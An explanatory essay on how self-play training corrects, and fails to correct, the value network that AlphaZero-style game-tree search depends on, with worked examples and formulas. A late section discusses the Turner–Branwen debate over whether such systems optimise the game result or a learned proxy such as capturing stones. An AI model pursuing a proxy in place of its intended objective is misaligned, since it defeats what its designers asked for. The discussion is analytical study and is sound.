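# How self-play training corrects the evaluator that game-tree search relies on, and which errors it misses

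## Why search is drawn to an evaluator's mistakes

Most strong game programs choose their moves by game-tree search. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, and plays the move that leads to the best scores. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, traces this pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same pairing. People wrote most of the evaluation function by hand in programs of that generation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, and KataGo, an open-source Go program, instead use a neural network trained by self-play, which means on games in which the program plays both sides.

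The search chooses moves based on the network's ratings, and some of those ratings are wrong. So it can choose a move because the move is good or because the network overrates it. During training, the program plays many of the overrated moves, often loses with them, and retrains the network on the results. How much this corrects the network depends on which mistakes come up in the games it plays.

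### One position with three moves

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Both players see the whole board and nothing is left to chance, so every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play correctly from there on. This value is +1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and -1 if Black wins. The rules give the value of a finished game, and we can work backwards from there to find the value of every earlier position. If White is to move, a position's value is the highest among the positions White can move to, and if Black is to move, it is the lowest among the positions Black can move to. This can be done by hand for noughts and crosses, but Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*), too many for any computer to work through.

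Suppose White is to move and has three legal moves, A, B and C. All three lead to a draw with correct play, so the position after each has a true value of 0. A program doesn't have access to these true values, so AlphaZero uses three components in their place.

The evaluator, or value network, is trained to predict the result of the game from a given position, here as a number from -1 (a loss for White) to +1 (a win for White). Suppose it gives -0.2 after move A, 0 after B and +0.3 after C. The policy network gives each legal move a prior probability before the search looks ahead, say 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. The value and policy networks are usually two outputs of a single network, as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains.

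The third component is the tree search, which in AlphaZero is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass, called a visit, starts at the current position and moves down the tree, preferring moves with a high prior, a high average value so far, or few earlier visits. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the evaluator rates that position, and the program includes the rating in the running average of every move along the path. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program plays one of the most-visited moves.

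In the example, one visit to each move returns -0.2, 0 and +0.3, and most of the following visits go through C and examine Black's replies. If the evaluator correctly rates the position after Black's best reply at 0, C's average falls and its lead over B mostly disappears. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes this as search challenging the network's first impression, since a promising move may turn out to allow a strong reply. But the evaluator may make the same mistake about the positions after Black's reply and the ones that follow. Then every deeper visit again returns about +0.3, and White plays C.

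Search filters out some errors by itself, mainly those that disappear a move or two later. Errors that persist along a whole line of play get through, and these are probably common because a neural network tends to give similar ratings to similar positions, and a position usually resembles the one two moves later.

### How picking the highest rating picks the error

The evaluator in the example has little overall bias, since its three errors average about +0.03. But it leads White to choose C, whose rating is 0.3 too high. The moves are equally good, so C ranks first only because of its error.

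*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate of the option picked is too high on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's worked case, in which all options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

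The proof is short. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best, with $\tilde v$ for estimates and $v$ for true values. The estimate of $i^*$ is at least as high as that of $i'$, and its true value is at most as high, so

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the average of the left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the chosen option, cannot be negative.

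The effect is weaker when the moves clearly differ in quality or when the evaluator's errors are correlated. If one move wins a queen and the others win nothing, a small error will not change the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the original article's simulation results for options of unequal value, but the disappointment still shrank as the gaps between the options grew. Correlated errors matter less because an evaluator that overrates all of White's moves by the same amount still ranks them in the same order. Search therefore probably has the most trouble in positions where several moves are nearly equal in value but lead to very different kinds of game.

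Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, found the same effect in an algorithm called Q-learning. This algorithm estimates the value of every available action and uses the highest estimate in its calculations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that when $m$ actions are equally good and the errors are spread uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, the highest estimate is too high by $\epsilon\,(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. For errors of up to 0.3, the average overestimate is 0.15 with three moves and 0.28 with thirty, a fairly normal number of legal moves in chess.

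Their main theorem does not require the errors to be random. If the errors over $m$ equally good actions sum to zero and their mean square is $C > 0$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. In the example, changing the error on move A from -0.2 to -0.3 makes the three errors sum to zero. $C$ is then 0.06, so the theorem guarantees an excess of at least 0.17. The actual excess is 0.3.

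One demonstration by van Hasselt and colleagues matters more for self-play than their formulas do. They took ten actions that all had the same true value in every state, and fitted a curve for each action to the exact true values at a sample of states. The curves were still inaccurate between the sampled states, and the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve, which passed through every sample, was less accurate between them. Training on correct values therefore fixes the evaluator at the sampled states, but taking the maximum still favours overestimates elsewhere.

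The same authors measured the effect in DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari video games. DQN's value estimates ended up well above the scores it achieved, and in two games where the gap became extreme, its scores dropped as the overestimation set in. This result does not carry over directly to AlphaZero. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in its training target, so the network learns the overestimate and passes it on to other states. AlphaZero's value target is the game's final outcome, which, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out, exists only once the game has ended, so an overestimate can steer the search without being copied into the value target.

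AlphaZero's search also averages where Q-learning takes a maximum. *HAVER* (2024), a statistical study of how to estimate the largest of several averages, notes that UCT, an earlier form of Monte Carlo tree search, values a position by the average over everything tried from it. Averaging reduces the overestimate but does not remove it, because the visits are unevenly spread. Suppose every visit to A, B or C returns the same rating as the first. The average is +0.03 if the visits are split equally, and +0.19 if seven out of ten go through C, two through B and one through A.

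Unfamiliar moves have a further advantage because there are more of them. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) compares the policy's own move with all the alternatives together, for a search that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the best result. With three options at each step and three steps of lookahead, the policy's move leads to 9 end positions and the other two moves lead to 18. The highest of a larger set of noisy ratings tends to be a bigger overestimate, and the paper proves that the upward bias is always larger for the alternatives. The proof applies to problems with a single decision-maker. In a board game, the search chooses moves for both players, and each player's choices favour lines that the evaluator overrates for that player. These two biases partly offset each other in the final rating, but they need not cancel in any particular line.

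### When an overestimate costs something

None of this shows that search makes a program play worse. In the example, all three moves draw, so White loses nothing by choosing C. An error does harm when it ranks a worse move above a better one, as it would if C lost but the evaluator still rated it at +0.3. *Predicting The Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree* (2013) calls such a reversal a heuristic flaw. For games without draws, it measures how often an evaluator makes this error as the probability that a position is a forced win, given that the evaluator rates a lost position at least as high.

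According to an old theoretical result, searching deeper makes decisions more and more random for a large class of game trees and evaluation functions, unless the search reaches the end of the game. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) contrasts this result with the many working programs for which looking ahead plainly helps. It also examines board splitting, a game that showed the problem even with a reasonably accurate evaluation function. The problem disappeared with a new evaluation function that corrected one particular flaw. So the harm depends on what kind of mistakes the evaluator makes, and a training method that removed the mistakes that cause the problem would leave search mostly beneficial.

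### From the worry to adversarial training

The selection effect suggests a more general worry about planners. If a planner looks for the highest-scoring option and the scorer gives some bad options very high scores, the planner will tend to find those options, and a more thorough planner will find more of them. The search then exploits the scorer's errors as an adversary would, even though both are parts of the same program and nobody need have intended it.

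A practical planner never considers most of the options, which seems to give it partial protection from the evaluator's mistakes. *Ranked Reward* (2018) describes AlphaZero's search as concentrating on moves that have both a high prior and a high estimated value. The priors come from training on moves that earlier searches preferred, so bizarre positions that the evaluator judges very badly may never come up. The protection is incomplete because the policy network learns to imitate the search. If repeated searches settle on C, the prior for C will rise.

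A second reply is that the scorer need not keep its flaws. If the program acts on an inflated score during training and the result is bad, training can lower the score. A deliberate version of this in machine learning, called adversarial training, trains a model on inputs selected because the model gets them wrong.

The standard example is an image classifier. The developer starts with a photograph of a cat that the classifier labels correctly, then searches for a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier answer "dog". The developer adds the altered picture to the training data with the label "cat", which is still correct because the change was so small, and retrains the classifier. The retrained classifier will have weak spots of its own, so the developer attacks it in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a somewhat effective defence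 for image classifiers that takes a lot of computation.

Much of self-play fits this description. The search finds the input when it chooses C because of the inflated rating, and the program plays C. The game continues to its end, where the rules determine the winner, so the label requires no human judgement. KataGo's value output, for instance, learns to predict whether the program wins the self-play game. The next search then uses the retrained network. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes its modified search as a "self-adversarial attack" on the network's misevaluations, but adds that ordinary search passes over some of these positions.

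The comparison with attacks on image classifiers is inexact in important ways, though. An attack starts from the correct label and can measure how wrong the classifier is, but a game search has no such label and can only look for high ratings, many of which are deserved. It also doesn't favour good moves that the evaluator rates too low. Self-play training uses the game's result as a label, and that result depends on how both sides play the remaining moves, whereas "cat" remains true of the altered photograph whatever the classifier does. If C loses to a single precise reply and Black misses it, White may well win, and the result supports the inflated rating. Positions that the search examined but the game never reached get no result.

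There are still decent reasons to be optimistic about self-play. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go means a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. They also expected self-play to have already found the easy exploits and made the program immune to them. They then looked for harder ones in KataGo and found some.

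The thesis to test is that self-play is adversarial training of the evaluator by the same search that relies on it. Whether it holds depends on which overvalued lines the program plays and learns to rate correctly after they are refuted, and which errors it never encounters because neither side has a reason to play into the positions where they occur.

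## AlphaZero: how an overvalued line is played out and corrected

AlphaZero took its training method from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the method, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extends it to chess and shogi with few changes. The program starts with the rules of the game and a network with random weights. The network guides a search that chooses the moves of a game, the program retrains the network on that game, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind (2017) described the gain from each iteration as small, but a stronger program produces better training games, so the gains build on each other.

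In this example, White has two legal moves. Move A draws with correct play, and the evaluator correctly rates the resulting position at 0. Move B loses by force, so its true value is -1, but the evaluator gives +0.4 to the position after B and to every later position that White's search reaches. Black's refutation lies beyond that search.

### One training cycle

The network takes a position $s$ and returns

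$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ contains the prior for each legal move, and $v$ predicts the result for the player to move. The ratings in the example stay in White's terms.

The search then builds its tree. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the tree records the prior $P(s,a)$, the number of visits $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions that the search has reached through that move. Every visit starts at the position on the board and follows, at each step, the move with the highest value of

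$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

In this rule, called PUCT, the second term is the bonus for a high prior and few visits, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets its size. When the search averages a new rating into the moves along the path, it reverses the sign at each step because the players alternate. If a visit reaches the end of the game, the search uses the game's actual result instead of the network's rating.

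Suppose A and B each have a prior of 0.5 and the search makes 800 visits, with $c_{\text{puct}}$ at 1.5, the setting in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. PUCT keeps the two moves' scores roughly equal, so B ends up with about 751 visits and A with about 49.

Averaging does not correct the evaluator's error in the line after B. In the chess and shogi paper, Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions, whereas a minimax search carries the biggest errors up to the position on the board. But errors cancel only if they differ from one position to the next. The evaluator overrates the whole line after B, so the average is too high as well.

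After the last visit, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities. If $N_a$ is the number of visits to move $a$ from the position on the board, the probability of playing that move is

$$\pi_a = \frac{N_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N_b^{1/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favors the most-visited move. At $\tau = 1$ the program plays each move in proportion to its visits, so White plays B in about 94% of games and A in 6%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, White's chance of playing B approaches 100%. To get a variety of positions, AlphaGo Zero used $\tau = 1$ for the first 30 moves of each training game and a temperature near zero after that.

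The program then plays the move, keeps the part of the tree below it for the next search, and discards the rest. When the game ends, the result $z$ is +1, 0 or -1. For every turn, the program stores the position, the probabilities $\pi$ from its search, and the result from the point of view of the player to move. **Only these played positions receive a value target.** AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training, so the network evaluates up to 800 positions for every one that receives a result. The other searched positions influence $\pi$, but $\pi$ is a target only for the policy output at the played position.

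The retraining minimises the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Reducing the squared error moves $v$ towards the result of the game. The middle term is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\pi$, so it trains the policy network to predict how the search distributes its visits. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

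If a position occurs in many games, the prediction $v$ that minimizes the average squared error is the average result of those games. The evaluator therefore learns how well the current program does from that position, which matches the true value only if both sides play the rest of the game correctly. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $v$ is $-2(z-v)$, where $z$ is the game's result. A small step on one example therefore moves the prediction in proportion to its distance from the result, so a surprising loss changes the evaluator more than an expected one.

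The new network then plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero first tested each candidate in 400 games against the current best network and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights, so a correction affects the next games immediately.

Not every result comes from the rules of the game. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned when its search values fell below a threshold, and the resignation counted as a loss. If the evaluator underrates a winning position, the game can be wrongly recorded as a loss, and training on that result reinforces the error. AlphaGo Zero therefore played 10% of its games to the end, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game it could have won. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a system that plays 20% of its games to the end and sets a stricter limit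 on mistaken resignations.

### When the search finds the refutation

Now suppose that the search can reach Black's refutation of B. It has made 100 visits to B, each returning +0.4, when it reaches this reply, and every later visit returns -1. After 40 of these later visits, B's average is down to 0, and after a few more it is clearly below A's. The search shifts to A, and White plays A.

The search makes this correction within a single turn, before the mistake can harm White's position. The correction also trains the policy network, because A's share of the visits goes into $\pi$. But it does not directly correct the evaluator. White never played B, so the position after B has no value target and may keep its rating of +0.4. In the next game the search has to find the refutation again, though it will give B fewer visits because B's prior has fallen.

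More search changes the program's choice fairly often. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a trained network's preferred move after 600 visits matched its choice after 10,000 visits in only 72.4% of positions. Not all of these changes involve a refutation, and some are probably between moves of nearly equal value. Still, a training search of several hundred visits misses a good deal that a longer search would find.

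A search can miss a refutation that is too many moves deep, but it can also miss one that is a single move away if that move has a low prior. If the evaluator gives all of Black's replies the same value, PUCT spreads the visits roughly in proportion to their priors. A reply with prior $p$ then gets its first visit only after the search has visited the position about $1/p$ times. For a prior of one in ten thousand, that is about 10,000 visits, so an 800-visit search will miss the reply.

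### When White plays the move and loses

In the original example, the search misses the refutation and White usually plays B. Black then runs its own search with the same network, but it can find what White missed because its search starts one move later and spends all its new visits on the position after B. White's search had to divide its visits between its own two moves and all of Black's replies to them. The program also adds random noise to the priors of the current player's moves, which are now Black's replies to B. If Black still doesn't see the refutation, it may stumble into it a few moves later, when the win is closer.

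Black wins, and every position from the game goes into the training data with a loss for White. Suppose each round of training moves the evaluator's rating of B a tenth of the way towards -1. The gap between the rating and the true value starts at 1.4 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each time, so after $n$ rounds

$$v(B) = -1 + 1.4 \times 0.9^{\,n}.$$

The position before the move also appears in the lost games. Its true value is 0, since White could have played A. White plays the higher-rated move in every round. If the evaluator starts by rating this position 0 and also moves that rating by a tenth of the gap, the two ratings change as follows.

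| Rounds completed | Rating of B | Rating of the position before the move | White's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | 0 | B |
| 1 | +0.26 | -0.10 | B |
| 2 | +0.13 | -0.19 | B |
| 3 | +0.02 | -0.27 | B |
| 4 | -0.08 | -0.34 | A |

After four rounds White switches to A, and the lost games stop, but the evaluator still overrates B by 0.92. Bringing the rating within 0.1 of the true value would have taken about 26 rounds, and White has no reason to play B that often. Self-play corrects an error only while the error affects which move White chooses. The correction goes further when the alternative is worse. If A had a rating and true value of -0.5, White would have kept playing B for ten rounds.

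The remaining overestimate of B is harmless as long as A is available. In a similar position where White's only alternative to B is a move rated at -0.2, White would prefer B and lose, and the correction would resume.

The lost games also created a new error in the rating of the position before the move. The position is drawn, but its rating fell to -0.34 because White made a mistake there. If White keeps reaching the position, A will produce draws and the rating will recover. If the lower rating leads White to avoid the position, the rating may stay too low because neither player will test it.

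All of this assumes that Black punishes B every time. Suppose instead that Black finds the refutation and wins in 30% of games, and loses the other 70%. White's average result is then 0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4, the same as the evaluator's rating. The rating correctly predicts the program's own games, so further training will not lower it until Black finds the refutation more often.

### What generalisation and exploration add

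Each training step changes neural network weights that affect the ratings of many positions, whereas the example treats B's rating as a separate number. If B fails because of an exposed king, for example, White will lose other games with an exposed king, and training on those games may keep lowering B's rating after White stops playing it. This probably removes much of the remaining error in practice. But if the position after B resembles positions that White wins, training on those may raise B's rating again, perhaps until White plays B and loses once more.

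Exploration helps more directly. After four rounds, when B is rated -0.08, a search with equal priors still gives it about 23% of 800 visits. At a temperature of 1, White therefore plays B in almost a quarter of games, and the evaluator keeps learning about it.

The policy network works against this. It learns to predict the visit shares, so B's prior falls to about 0.23, and the next search gives B only about 10% of its visits. After one more such update the share is about 4%, even if B's rating has not changed. These figures assume that the policy network copies the shares exactly and that there is no noise. So the program can stop testing a move because it tested it less in the previous round.

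AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero limit this effect by mixing noise into the priors at the position on the board:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a.$$

Here $\eta$ is a random division of probability among the legal moves. AlphaGo Zero drew it from a Dirichlet distribution set to concentrate most of the probability on a few moves, and AlphaZero adjusted this setting to the typical number of legal moves in each game. A move that the policy network has nearly ruled out can therefore occasionally get a noticeable prior. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues say that the noise lets the search try any move and still reject the bad ones.

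The noise can make the search visit a move more often, but the resulting position gets a value target only if the program plays the move. After move 30, AlphaGo Zero always played the most-visited move, so the noise could produce a result for a different move only by changing which move the search visited most. Random move choice can also produce misleading labels, because when the program plays a bad move by chance and loses, the sound positions before that move are labelled as losses too.

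### The evidence that the cycle works

The best-known results remain the main evidence for the method. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 visits per move. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for about 40 days on 29 million games.

This larger version reached 5,185 on the Elo scale with five seconds of search per move. A lead of 200 points on that scale corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The same network without any search, playing the move with the highest prior, reached 3,055, so search during play added more than 2,000 points. But the network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used search and was rated 3,144. Through training, the network had gained much of the skill that the earlier version needed search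 to achieve.

The AlphaZero preprint reports 44 million training games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) gives the final match results. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

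Recent work needs far less computation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* trained a network in 2.5 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using 3.25 million completed games. The network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 visits per move and 3,251 with 100,000. These ratings are on a different scale from AlphaGo Zero's, but in both systems training improves the network and search still adds a great deal.

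Ratings show that the cycle removes errors that lose games against the opponents in the test, but not how accurate the evaluator is in positions that the program avoids. Changes in AlphaGo Zero's choice of joseki, the standard sequences of moves in a corner, are more direct evidence of the correction. After 10 hours of training it favoured a weak corner move. By 47 hours it most often played a sequence that is also common among professionals, and later it favoured a new variation. This looks like the example on a larger scale, although the paper does not report the ratings behind each change.

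AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, which are among the first things human beginners pick up. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. A plausible reason is that each step is easy but the outcome lies dozens of moves ahead, too deep for the search to resolve while the evaluator is still poor.

### Learning from something other than the final result

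The final result is an honest label but a crude one, since every position in a lost game gets the same -1, including those that came before the mistake. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* tests an older alternative. For each played position, the program looks at every legal move and uses the best rating one move ahead as the target:

$$y(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) - V(s_a) \right].$$

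Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and $R$ is the result if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise. The minus sign appears because $V(s_a)$ is the rating from the opponent's point of view. (The formula leaves out a discount factor that the method allows.)

In the example, this target would no longer count B's loss against the position before the move once the evaluator rated B below A, because the target would then be A's rating of 0. But the evaluator would learn more slowly that B loses, because the information would move back from the end of the game one move per round, whereas the final result reaches every played position at once. This target also copies the evaluator's mistakes. At the start, the target for the position before the move would be +0.4, which is B's inflated rating.

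This is the same danger as in Q-learning, and the authors expected training to be unstable, but it was stable in every run. It also produced more accurate evaluators than their version of AlphaZero in Connect Four and on a small board of Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides. They suggest that errors may partly cancel as they are passed back to earlier positions, because the players alternate and an overestimate for one becomes an underestimate for the other a move earlier. They have not tested this hypothesis separately.

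Their evaluator also improved a separately trained program in Othello and 9×9 Go when it replaced that program's own evaluator and the search stayed the same. The experiments do not cover chess or full-size Go, so it is too early to say that AlphaZero was trained on the wrong target.

A milder change mixes the search's estimate into the final result. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gives the search value a weight of up to 10%. If the search returns the evaluator's rating for B unchanged, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.91 per round instead of 0.90, and White still stops choosing B after four rounds. With a weight of 100%, the rating would never change, because the evaluator would be trained on its own mistaken rating, without the new information that the final result provides.

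The same project uses a search value alone as the label when a game reaches the maximum length without a result. When the team played some of these games to the end, the search value predicted the outcome better than a count of the remaining pieces did, especially with a later and stronger network. The search value is a reasonable substitute for a result, but if the search and the evaluator share a mistake about the final position, the label will contain it too.

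### Does the system optimise for winning?

The correction of the evaluator is also central to a dispute between Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer. Turner had argued that trained systems generally do not optimise reward. Branwen objected that systems that plan are an exception, and gave the example of AlphaZero, whose reward is the result of the game.

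Branwen argues that if the search expanded the whole game tree, every line would end in a result determined by the rules, and the evaluator's mistakes would no longer matter. On this view, the network is a cache of approximate answers that saves the search from working everything out again. The answers come from game results, and the system eventually corrects the wrong ones. Branwen also points out that Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead if this makes the win safer, because they maximise the chance of winning and gain nothing from a larger margin.

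Turner replies that AlphaZero's search mostly looks for positions that the network rates highly, and only occasionally reaches the actual end of a game. He accepts that a search based mainly on the reward would be optimising the reward. But he doesn't think that training an evaluator on results and then searching with it makes the combined system an optimiser of those results. The evaluator might have learned something that only correlated with winning in past games, such as capturing pieces.

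Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. The side that chased captures presumably lost to better play, and the network was then trained on those results. So Turner is right that the system can pursue a proxy for winning, and Branwen is right that training tends to correct the proxy when pursuing it loses games.

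The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "eventually". Branwen's argument is sound for a search that covers the whole tree, but a search of 800 or 1,600 visits covers almost none of it and takes most of its values from the evaluator. More training does not guarantee full correction either, since White stops playing B while B's rating is still 0.92 too high. The mechanism therefore supports a weaker claim than Branwen's, that the system corrects mistakes as long as they affect its choices and its opponent punishes them.

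Whether this is enough to call the system an optimiser of its reward depends only on what one means by the term. A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* takes a position in between, which fits the mechanism quite well. It describes programs of this kind as a search that directly maximises reward, guided by rules of thumb that the network has learned from earlier searches. In AlphaZero, however, the search maximises the true result only along lines that it follows to the end of the game.

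## A small game tree: which errors neither player ever tests

In the two-move example, the overrated move was White's own, and White kept playing it until enough losses had lowered the move's rating. The result is different when the overrated position can be reached only if Black chooses a particular move. In the smallest tree that shows this, White can play A or B, and Black can answer A with C or D.

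```
White to move
├── B
└── A  (Black to move)
    ├── C
    └── D
```

All scores are from White's point of view, so White wants high ones and Black wants low ones. C is a draw, and the evaluator correctly rates it 0.

Suppose D is also a draw and the evaluator is wrong only about B, which it rates +0.4 even though B loses by force. As before, White plays B and keeps losing until B's rating falls below 0.

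Now suppose the evaluator rates B correctly and makes the same mistake about D. Black wins by force after D, but the rating of +0.4 makes it look bad for Black. Black plays C instead, and the game ends in a draw. No training game passes through D, so D never gets a value target, even though Black could have won every one of them by playing it.

### Who decides whether the position occurs

In a zero-sum game, a rating that is 1.4 too high for White is also 1.4 too low for Black. Every error therefore makes one player more likely to play into the position and the other less likely.

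Let $v$ be the true value of a position, $\hat v$ the search's rating of it, and $m$ the rating of the best alternative for the player who decides whether to enter it. Assume $m$ is accurate. The error in $\hat v$ changes the player's decision only if $m$ lies between $v$ and $\hat v$. If the error makes the position look too good to the player, the player enters when it should stay out, and the game produces a result that contradicts the rating. If the error makes the position look too bad, the player stays out when it should enter, and the game produces no result that tests the rating.

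So self-play tests an error when the player whose chances the evaluator overestimates can steer the game into the misjudged position. The error survives when reaching that position requires a move by the player whose chances the evaluator underestimates, because that player avoids the move.

Two players with different evaluators would sometimes discover the error by chance. If Black used a second network that rated D at -0.2, Black would play D in the first game and win. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so both overestimate White's chances after D, and Black avoids it.

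Whether self-play finds an error also depends on the discouraged player's alternatives. If C were rated +0.8, Black would choose D, rated +0.4, and discover that it wins. Self-play therefore tends to expose errors in forced lines, and errors are most likely to survive where the discouraged player has an alternative that looks better. On a longer route, the discouraged player makes roughly half the moves, and if that player prefers an alternative to even one of them, the position stays out of the training games.

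### Four ways an error survives

Two more moves for White, E and F, complete the tree. Each row below can be read on its own, and the alternative in each is rated 0.

| Position | True value | Evaluator's rating | Who decides on entry | Why the error survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | -1 | +0.4 | Black | Black prefers C |
| E | -1 | +0.4 | White | The search finds Black's winning reply, so White avoids E |
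| A | -1 | 0 | White | White plays A, but Black misses the win with D |
| F | -1 | -0.1 | White | White rarely plays F, or the network cannot represent what makes it lose |

**The player who would have to enter D underrates it.** The error does no visible damage in self-play. Earlier versions of the program probably avoid D too, so matches against them won't reveal it either. It harms White when an opponent who doesn't rely on the program's ratings plays D. The cyclic attack that Wang and colleagues found against KataGo is an example.

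**The search always sees the refutation of E.** The error favours White, so White would play E if the evaluator alone chose the moves. But the search finds Black's winning reply, so White doesn't play it and the raw rating stays at +0.4, as in the earlier example.

*Search-contempt* gives an example from chess. White could push a pawn to d6, and the raw network rated the resulting position at 0.004, roughly a draw. The paper gives its objective value as -0.82, close to a loss for White. Ordinary search preferred a rook move that kept the game level, so the misjudged position would stop appearing in ordinary self-play. One move after the pawn push, the network's rating was -0.34, which is closer to the objective value. This is a single example, and the objective value presumably comes from a longer search rather than a proof.

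The search corrects the error at E every time because E is one move away and gets enough visits for the search to examine Black's replies. If a similar position lies eight moves ahead, the search may reach it only once, and that visit returns the raw +0.4. The same error can therefore distort decisions made much earlier in the game.

**The program plays A, but both sides miss the refutation.** White plays A in every game, Black answers with C, and every game is drawn. Training brings A's rating to 0, which correctly predicts the program's own results. A's true value is -1, because Black could refute it with D. Ten million more draws would not change the rating, so a position's rating can be wrong even with a lot of data about it.

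The errors at A and D depend on each other, and this is true more generally. Suppose the program keeps repeating a line whose result differs from the true value of its starting position. Then at least one player made a mistake along the way. Both sides play correctly after the last mistake, so the game's result is the true value of the position that mistake led to, and training brings that position's rating to this value. The player keeps making the mistake only if the correct move is still rated no better. Since the correct move is better, its rating must be too low from that player's point of view.

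A stable error in a line that the program plays all the time therefore depends on an untested error like the one at D. This assumes that the network can fit the results and that the program chooses moves without randomness. Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's expectations are right about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would have happened after different moves.

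**The error at F may persist because the position is too rare or because the network cannot represent the pattern.** F's rating of -0.1 is far too high but still below 0, so White plays F only when a random choice selects it. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. If a pattern appears in one position in a million, the network trains on it about 2,900 times, or roughly once every 244 steps. Between two examples, it trains on about a million other positions, and those updates may undo part of the correction.

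More examples would not help if the network cannot separate the pattern from something more common. Suppose it gives the same rating to F and to a large class of similar positions that average -0.1, and that positions like F make up a share $q$ of the combined class. The rating with the lowest squared error is

$$(1-q)(-0.1) + q(-1).$$

With $q$ at 1%, this is -0.109. The network has learned from F and gives it the best rating it can, but it still overrates F by almost 0.9.

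It is hard to predict which patterns cause this. Convolutional networks process a board through small neighbouring regions. Silver and colleagues note that this suits Go, because its rules are about adjacent points. They consider chess and shogi arguably less suitable, since a queen can cross the board in one move. In any of these games, patterns that depend on distant parts of the board are plausible causes. Researchers can measure the errors on rare positions directly in games small enough to solve completely.

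### How far exploration noise reaches

So far both players have always chosen the move that the search rates highest. AlphaZero sometimes plays other moves in its training games, because it adds Dirichlet noise to the priors and samples moves in proportion to their visit counts.

Smaller values of the Dirichlet distribution's parameter $\alpha$ concentrate the noise on fewer moves. Silver and colleagues used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, a given move gets 1/30 of the noise on average, but about one time in forty it gets more than a fifth. The noise makes up a quarter of the final prior, so even a share of a fifth raises a prior of 0.05 to only about 0.09.

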